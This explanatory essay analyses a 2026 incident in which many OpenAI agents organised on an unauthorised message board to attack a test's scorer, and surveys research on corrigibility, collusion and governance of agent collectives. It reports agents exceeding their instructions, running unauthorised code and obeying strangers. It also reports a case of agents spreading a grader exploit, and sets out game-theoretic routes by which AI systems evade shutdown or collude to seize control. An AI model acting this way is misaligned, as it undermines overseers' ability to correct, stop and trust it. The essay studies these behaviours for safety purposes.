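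The rules often failed because nothing enforced them. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its project despite a hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another agent kept blocking a shared queue and "ignored our pause requests".

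Agents also could not reliably tell who had sent an order, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check that the messages came from the same sender. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature only identified the sender, and nobody had given any of these agents authority over the others.

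### Why some agents risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, especially agents with little computing budget left. Many volunteers also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they weren't meant to have. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

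A poor chance of passing doesn't by itself make volunteering rational. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain 1. An agent that counts everyone's success equally should volunteer, but one that counts only its own should refuse. The volunteers must have given some weight to the others' success, or to what the others told them to do.

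Both motives appear in their reasoning. Some agents helped even though they would have stopped running before the results arrived, and called this altruistic. Others responded to pressure. One agent, which had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective," promised to run an experiment, tried to delay it, and was told that its sacrifice would save hundreds. But the agent that invented one kind of risky experiment prepared a version for itself, decided the danger to its own task was too great, and removed it minutes before finishing.

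Shulman predicted sacrifices like these in superorganisms of copies, where an owner would choose members willing to make them. The agents here thought they had little to lose, mainly because of a mistake. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist. Sharing information spread this correlated failure, because newcomers learned about the supposed check from the board.

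### How agents reasoned about joining

METR's AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. The table shows the main reasons they found for joining, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
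| Access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nobody had time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to learn something useful for the test, and only a quarter because of an assignment or a division of labour. But agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. METR also did not notice any agents free-riding by leaving the general work to others and concentrating on their own tasks.

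Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that post as permission. Others refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

The same deference could also restrain the group. One agent wanted to email a stranger for access to some data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. So the effect of deferring to the group depended heavily on which member answered.

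### How reliable the account is

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. METR also worries that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

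The basic counts are more trustworthy than the accounts of motives. METR's analysts could trace nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the transcripts, so the records seem close to complete. The successor's share of assignments is less certain, because it depends on what the analysts counted as an assignment.

The case is also a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would do this. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards. In a later test, it found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce its models' tendency to break into computer systems more than 100-fold. About 95% of the participants ran on one internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The 1,200 agents that joined were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that started the test (6% if 20,000 started, for example).

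### Where the organisation came from

The clearest cause is that many agents had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to take part, perhaps because they had more time to look for other options.

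Impossible tasks explain why agents looked for help and why a general solution appealed to so many of them, but not why they took orders from strangers. An agent in that position could have stopped and reported that its task was broken.

Training is a plausible explanation for the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to hand work to subagents and to exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes some models generalised from this and began to improvise when they didn't have the tool. Agents had already built message boards without permission during training, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

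Training agents as subagents may by itself make them too ready to obey any agent that gives them work, or the cause may have been the reward for improvised message boards. Developers could test this by training otherwise similar models with one of the two left out. If ordinary subagent training is enough, every company that builds teams of agents has the problem. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, though less egregiously, so the behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

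Imitation could explain why participation in the attack rose so quickly, from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent made a breakthrough. But the breakthrough also gave each agent a new reason to think the attack would work, so they might have joined regardless of what their peers did. It would help distinguish these explanations to tell some agents only about the breakthrough, and others about both the breakthrough and their peers' reactions.

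A similar case suggests that social pressure can help bad behaviour spread. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent discovered a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread within 27 minutes, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. These agents had permission to collaborate, so bad behaviour can spread without a secret organisation.

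The three explanations mostly account for different parts of what happened. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to search for help, training made them ready to work with whoever they found, and imitation probably helped once there was a group to copy. The evidence is strongest for the effect of impossible tasks, because it comes from comparing solved and unsolved tasks within the same test.

### Was the group a single agent?

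The agents often called themselves a "swarm". According to *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, swarms usually have no leaders, and their members respond only to those nearby. This group had several leaders and a board that every member could read, so it was more like an improvised company. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the explanation for the swarm "relatively mundane". He may be right about how the agents work, but an ordinary mechanism can still produce a group that acts like an agent.

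The criterion for collective agency is whether treating a group as one agent predicts its behaviour, and this group met it fairly well at a large scale. Someone who assumed that the group wanted to pass the test could have predicted that it would share useful discoveries and move its members to promising projects, but not that members would overwrite each other's work. However, this judgement was made after the event, and nobody has tested such predictions on a similar group.

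### Would such groups become more ambitious?

This group's goal stayed narrow, but Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that future groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument has three steps: formation, drift and selection. Anderson considers the July incident mixed evidence for it.

Formation concerns which agents start or join a group. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than one with a modest goal, so it is less likely to succeed alone and has more reason to recruit others. The July agents looked for others after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goal of passing a test was ambitious. An agent with a modest goal may therefore seek more help than one with an ambitious goal if its task is impossible.

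Anderson expects that the agents that get stuck will increasingly be those with the most ambitious goals, because more capable agents will achieve easier goals alone. That seems right for tasks that are difficult but solvable. But greater ability won't help with an impossible task, so as long as developers keep setting such tasks, some groups will form around modest goals.

Drift happens inside the group. If agents sometimes pick up new goals, more ambitious goals should spread further, because agents that hold them want more influence. Suppose one agent in 1,000 picks up a more ambitious goal, and the ratio of agents with the new goal to agents with the old one doubles each round. After ten rounds, about half the group has the new goal. If the new goal is no more persuasive than the old one, its share stays at one in 1,000. The argument therefore depends on ambitious goals spreading more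 easily, and Anderson says it isn't clear that they do.

In July, the agents' methods became far more ambitious, but their final goal hardly changed. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. This changed whom they were working for, but the group still sought access and information in order to pass the test. The successor, for example, seems to have lost interest in the attack when its assistants found no connection between Hugging Face and the test. This is only weak evidence against drift in the final goal, because the group was active for just a few days before most of its members stopped.

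Selection concerns which groups survive. If developers keep shutting groups down, the ones that remain will tend to be persistent and hard to detect. Anderson's example is a message board that OpenAI unknowingly wiped in early July, after which agents built another. But the founder of the main July board seems to have started it without knowing about any other, because its task was impossible and it noticed that it could leave messages. The same conditions could therefore produce a new board even if no group survived the wipe.

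Persistence also doesn't imply ambition, since an agent can pursue a modest goal stubbornly. Selection could still work through training, which wiping a message board wouldn't stop. The internal model had trained while the earlier boards existed, and its training had rewarded some improvised cooperation, so its agents could have inherited a habit of cooperating even though the messages were gone. Anderson also expects accounts of the incident to end up in the training data of future models, though probably without a large effect.

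## Whether a collective can be corrected and shut down

Anderson's argument about selection applies to groups that survive attempts to shut them down, so it matters whether people can stop a whole group as well as its members. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask four things of a corrigible agent:

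- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents, so the agents it builds must be corrigible too.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers only to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Some of the agents of July 2026 were submissive in this sense when they took orders from strangers on a message board. Anderson warns that training can also cause the opposite problem, because agents trained to withstand exploitation by other agents may become more attached to their current goals and so less willing to accept correction.

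### Why one agent is already hard to correct

An agent that maximises a utility function usually has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it achieves little once it is off. The obvious remedy is to give it some utility for shutting down when told. Suppose a planning agent expects a utility of 100 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It can give up 5 units of utility either to hide a fault, so that they never press the button, or to alarm them, so that they always do.

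| Utility for shutting down when told | Leave the programmers alone | Hide the fault | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 95 | 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | 195 |

The agent avoids interfering with its programmers only if it values shutting down about as much as running. But the value of running keeps changing. If the agent finds a plan that makes running worth much more than shutting down, it again has a reason to hide faults.

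Soares and colleagues examined a version of a technique by Stuart Armstrong that keeps the two values equal. When someone presses the button, the agent's utility becomes

U_shutdown + E[U_normal | not pressed] − E[U_shutdown | pressed]

so its expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses it. The agent shuts down when told and won't pay anything to influence the button. Unfortunately, it also won't pay anything to make sure that the machines it controls shut down. Suppose it is writing software for cranes on a building site, and making them respond to the button would take one more minute. The formula fully compensates the agent for a shutdown even if the cranes keep swinging, so it saves the minute. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the cost and however bad the result. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but makes agents act as if they had false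 beliefs.

The technique also rewards an agent for manipulating when the button is pressed. If an agent gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it can build an arm that presses the button on tails, so that the button goes unpressed only on heads. The formula values a press at the average of the cases without one, so a press is then worth 10, and the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10.

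*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives a formal solution for a single agent by ranking five goals in strict order. Deference to people comes first and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. Developers would still have to get a trained network to follow that order.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes an agent that wants to keep its off switch because it is unsure what people want. Suppose an agent's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits for a person who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. But if the person is right only 55% of the time, waiting is worth 1.5, and the agent acts without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the incentive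 to wait can also disappear if the agent plays the game more than once or loses some value by asking the person.

### How corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group

Corrigibility would be compositional if every group of corrigible agents were corrigible. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that it isn't. In their model, each agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agents choose at the same time, without communicating. All of them and the person receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be. The person knows the true value *u* of an action and approves it with probability

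e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1)

where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time.

An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off when all the other agents are off. If its belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when

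|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide for itself.

Agrawal and colleagues define corrigibility for groups using Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent gains by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to wait and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options.

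Their example is a firm with one marketing manager and two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table shows the value each agent expects from each combination, with the first agent's value listed first.

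| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With agent 2 off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers waiting when agent 1 is off, so both are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 launches its campaign, agent 1 does better to launch too, because waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 also prefers to act if agent 2 waits, and if agent 1 acts, agent 2 prefers to act too. The only equilibrium in the table is for both to launch without asking.

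The proof for the general case compares what happens with and without an agent's action. If the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution is

*z* = (value of both actions together) − (value of the other action alone)

and the agent waits exactly when *z* meets the condition for a single agent. If the values simply add up, the other action cancels out and *z* is the value of the agent's own action. Individually corrigible agents therefore form a corrigible group, whatever their number. In the advertising example, *z* has a mean of 0.384 for agent 1 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16 and the agent acts.

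The agents don't need to disagree for this to happen. If each expects its action to be worth 0.4, and both acting adds a bonus of 0.15, each contributes 0.55 when the other acts. That is above the limit of 0.5, so both acting is an equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues call the safe case "knife-edge" because the guarantee can fail when the value of acting together differs even slightly from the sum of the separate values. Not every group is that fragile, though. An agent that expects 0.1 from its action would still wait with a bonus of up to 0.4. If each other active agent added 0.15, three would have to act before it exceeded the limit.

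The result also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, no agent could do better by acting than by waiting. Better tools for the manager would therefore help keep the agents corrigible, as would giving the agents tasks that have little effect on each other.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether each system trusts the other to wait. If a system believes the other will wait with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 2 + 4*p* from waiting and 3 + *p* from acting, so it should wait if *p* is above one third. A credible promise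 to wait could be enough to get the other system to wait too, but in the advertising example agent 1 would act even if it were sure that agent 2 would wait.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already worked out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and the person's rationality to keep asking for supervision. Neither model covers agents that talk, learn or take turns, so the models show more about which incentives can arise than about how often they will. Language-model agents may also wait from habit rather than calculation.

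### Stopping the members but not the project

A group can carry on after a shutdown order even if no agent reasons strategically. In an invented example, a company has twenty agents compiling a mailing list, and a supervisor notices that one of them is collecting children's addresses. The agent stops when the supervisor tells it to, but the lead agent sees an unfinished task and gives it to another agent, as it would after a crash. The supervisor stops that agent too, and the lead agent reassigns the task again. Nobody told the lead agent to stop, so every agent has obeyed its orders while the group continues to collect children's addresses.

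The supervisor wanted to stop the project, but the order reached only a worker. A lead agent that treated "stop" as a decision about the task would have asked before reassigning it. The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues also helps, because it makes an agent responsible for making sure everything it builds can be stopped. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for systems that track every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an order to stop can reach them all. It also calls for a safe way to resume the work if the order was a mistake.

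Even with a complete list of a collective's processes, its owners still have to decide what stopping it should mean. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has started constructing a building. Halting its machines at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built would require parts of the agent to keep working for days. Stopping a collective that runs a hospital's appointments raises the same problem, and its owners would be wise to decide in advance which jobs it should finish.

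### Losing the ability to learn from correction

People more often want to keep a system and teach it something than shut it down. A self-improving system can make this impossible without ever resisting, if its changes to itself leave it unable to learn from correction. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues call a system teachable if it can still absorb new corrections after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself. They call the loss of this ability structural incorrigibility and describe three ways it can happen.

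Self-modification can make an agent harder to correct in three ways. First, it can change the agent's concepts. An agent that compresses its picture of the world to work faster might drop the distinction between consenting and not objecting. It would then treat a correction about consent as an isolated exception and follow it only in the case it was shown. Second, self-modification can change the update rule, as in the earlier example of an agent whose edits weaken the effect of corrections. If each edit cuts the weight of corrections by 10%, that weight falls to 12% of its original value after twenty edits, and people need about eight times as many corrections for the same effect. Third, the agent's rule for accepting changes can prevent repair. An agent that accepts only changes that raise its score may reject the one that would make it respond to corrections again.

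None of this requires agents to want to avoid correction, although Wang and colleagues think pressure to avoid it could also arise, since corrections often lower an agent's score. Regular updates don't prevent the problem, because a system can record every correction and still repeat the same mistake.

The evidence that Wang and colleagues offer is thin. They trained a small model on an artificial task, stopping one version at a set point and training the other for longer. The two versions were almost equally accurate (91.7% and 91.5%). They then gave both the same correction and measured the improvement on related examples, which was 0.0050 for the first version and 0.0044 for the second. The second figure is 12% lower, but the results for each version varied by more than 0.003. The model also didn't modify itself; it only trained for longer. Better support comes from research they cite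 showing that networks that learn continually can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience.

One proposed safeguard is to require every self-modification to pass two tests, one for performance and one for teachability, which the agent should be unable to edit. The proposal would also reserve part of the network for corrections, which would reduce performance somewhat. A simpler option is for owners to restore an earlier version that could still learn. This works best if they notice the problem early, because they lose every improvement made since that version. In a collective, they would also have to restore earlier versions of shared notes and tools, or the old agent might learn the same bad habits from them.

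### Limiting what each agent can know and do

If individual corrigibility isn't enough, people can try to design the collective to be easier to correct. One option is to build it from deliberately limited agents, as Hyland and colleagues propose. A narrow agent can still be excellent at its task, just as a calculator is nearly perfect at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

A collective can be easier to correct than a single large model because people can trace a failure to one component and repair it without rebuilding the system. Suppose a hospital's system books two patients into the same operating theatre at the same time. If engineers replace the component that reads the calendar and the error disappears, that component was the likely cause. With a single model, they might have to retrain all of it, which could change other behaviour too.

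Tracing a failure to a single agent works less well when the failure comes from a combination of agents' actions. Suppose one agent prescribes a blood thinner, another prescribes a painkiller, and the two drugs together cause bleeding. Replacing either agent would have prevented the bleeding, so a test based on replacement identifies both as causes, even though each did its own job properly. The repair should then be made to the connection between them.

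A more serious difficulty, which Ngo raised about Drexler's services, is that whoever coordinates the components needs broad abilities. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestricted coordinator would bring back the single powerful agent at a higher level, but a coordinator that knows little about the work may divide it badly. They also expect problems familiar from human institutions, such as collusion and regulators coming to serve those they regulate. Their proposal seems best suited to work that people already know how to divide.

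### Using different systems in separate roles

Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can safely use very capable systems without trusting them, if the conditions make collusion a losing strategy. Collusion gets harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and more opposed. For example, one system could design a bridge while others earn a reward for each flaw they find in it. If ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of reporting a flaw that the designer tries to hide, the chance that none of them reports it is about 11%.

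The sellers that matched each other's prices without exchanging messages don't refute this, because their situation was almost the opposite. They ran on the same model, did the same job and had many rounds to learn that high prices were profitable.

Critics of relying on different goals to prevent collusion argue that sufficiently capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. Suppose two systems with unrelated goals each get nothing while people remain in control, and 100 if they take control themselves. Agreeing to seize control and toss a coin for it gives each an expected value of 50, so they have a reason to cooperate despite their different goals. A reward of 60 for exposing the plan would stop them from cooperating, but only if they believed that people would deliver it. The systems would also need a way to enforce the result of the toss, like the committee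 members who traded away their vetoes.

Drexler developed the argument with question-answering systems in mind, which are easier to keep apart than agents that share a workplace. It is most convincing for many different systems with short, limited tasks, and least convincing for two powerful agents that meet repeatedly. The systems also have to be truly different from each other. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a related proposal, in which AI systems with different values compete, cooperate and check each other's extremes. The researchers tested it by prompting AI systems to take on different roles, but if one model plays every role, the systems may have the same blind spots.

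### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a patchwork AGI, where AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do. It could arise without anybody deciding to build it, and there might be no clear moment when it arrived. They therefore want rules for the market in which the agents trade:

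- Each agent has a permanent identity that leads to a legal owner, and so does any agent that it helps to create.
- Agents build up reputations, which decide what work they can get.
- Agents leave a deposit before doing risky work, and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently.
- Automatic brakes slow or halt trading when activity rises suddenly.
- Agents pay for harm to others, for example through a fee for filling a shared database with near-duplicates.

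Identity matters most, because the other rules depend on it. An agent that can return under a new name has no reputation to lose. Deposits have to be large if bad behaviour is hard to prove. Suppose an agent can gain $500 by cheating and has a 20% chance of getting caught, in which case it gains nothing and loses its deposit. Cheating is then profitable on average if the deposit is less than $2,000.

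Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because people can regulate visible transactions without understanding how an AI works inside. They say the main weakness is that the market should be separate from the internet, banks and power grids, but agents are useful only if they can affect the world, and every connection is a way for harm to get out. People could approve the important actions, but there may be far too many to check.

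Safety also costs money. If careful agents charge 12 cents for a job and careless ones charge 10, customers may choose the careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but that works only if customers care about the difference. The market's rules also apply only to agents that use it. The agents of July 2026 traded and planned on a message board that OpenAI didn't know about.

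### Testing groups as well as models

Developers can't rely on tests of single agents to find these problems, because such a test may show that an agent is willing to misbehave, but not how a larger group would develop or what it could do. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 there were almost no tests of groups in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The exceptions were some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 and the simulated vending-machine competition.

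There are too many possible groups of agents to test them all. Fifty kinds of agent can form more than two million groups of five, before counting differences in instructions, tools or ways of communicating. A self-improving group can also reorganise itself after passing a test. Developers can still learn something about correction by testing a typical team. They could stop one member and see whether work on its task stops, or correct one member and see whether the others change their behaviour. They could repeat both tests after each major reorganisation.

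### Who answers for what nobody intended

Two sensible prescriptions can combine to harm a patient even though neither doctor's agent meant any harm. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in large groups the "problem of many hands". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard division of accountability into three parts: people can see what an institution did, make it justify its decisions, and impose consequences.

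Good records can provide the first part. The second is harder, because each agent may be able to explain only its own share of the work. The third is harder still. Deleting an agent doesn't compensate the patient, and the agent's owner can start another copy within seconds, so the consequences have to fall on someone with something to lose.

Making each agent's owner liable works when one agent is at fault, as when a dealer's agent lies about a used car. It works badly for the prescriptions, since each doctor can reasonably say that their own agent did nothing wrong. It would be better to hold liable whoever connected the agents, because they were in the best position to prevent the harm. Here that might be a hospital that let both agents prescribe without a shared record. For the many populations with no such organiser, Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying victims from forfeited deposits,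 along with insurance and new laws on shared responsibility.

One could also hold the group itself responsible. List and Pettit regard companies as real agents, and courts do fine them. But fines work because companies have money and managers who want to keep it. The group of July 2026 acted much like an agent for a few days, but it had no money and no such managers, so blaming it would mainly have excused the people who launched it.

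Rost adds that the power to override an AI authority must belong to identifiable human institutions that are capable of using it. Rost was writing about a superintelligent authority, but the requirement suits collectives too. If people can't follow what a group is doing, they can't judge its explanations, decide on fair consequences or correct it in detail, so several safeguards fail together. They may still be able to stop the group's work. For example, a hospital that can't tell which agent made a mistake can still switch off automatic prescribing and have doctors prescribe instead.
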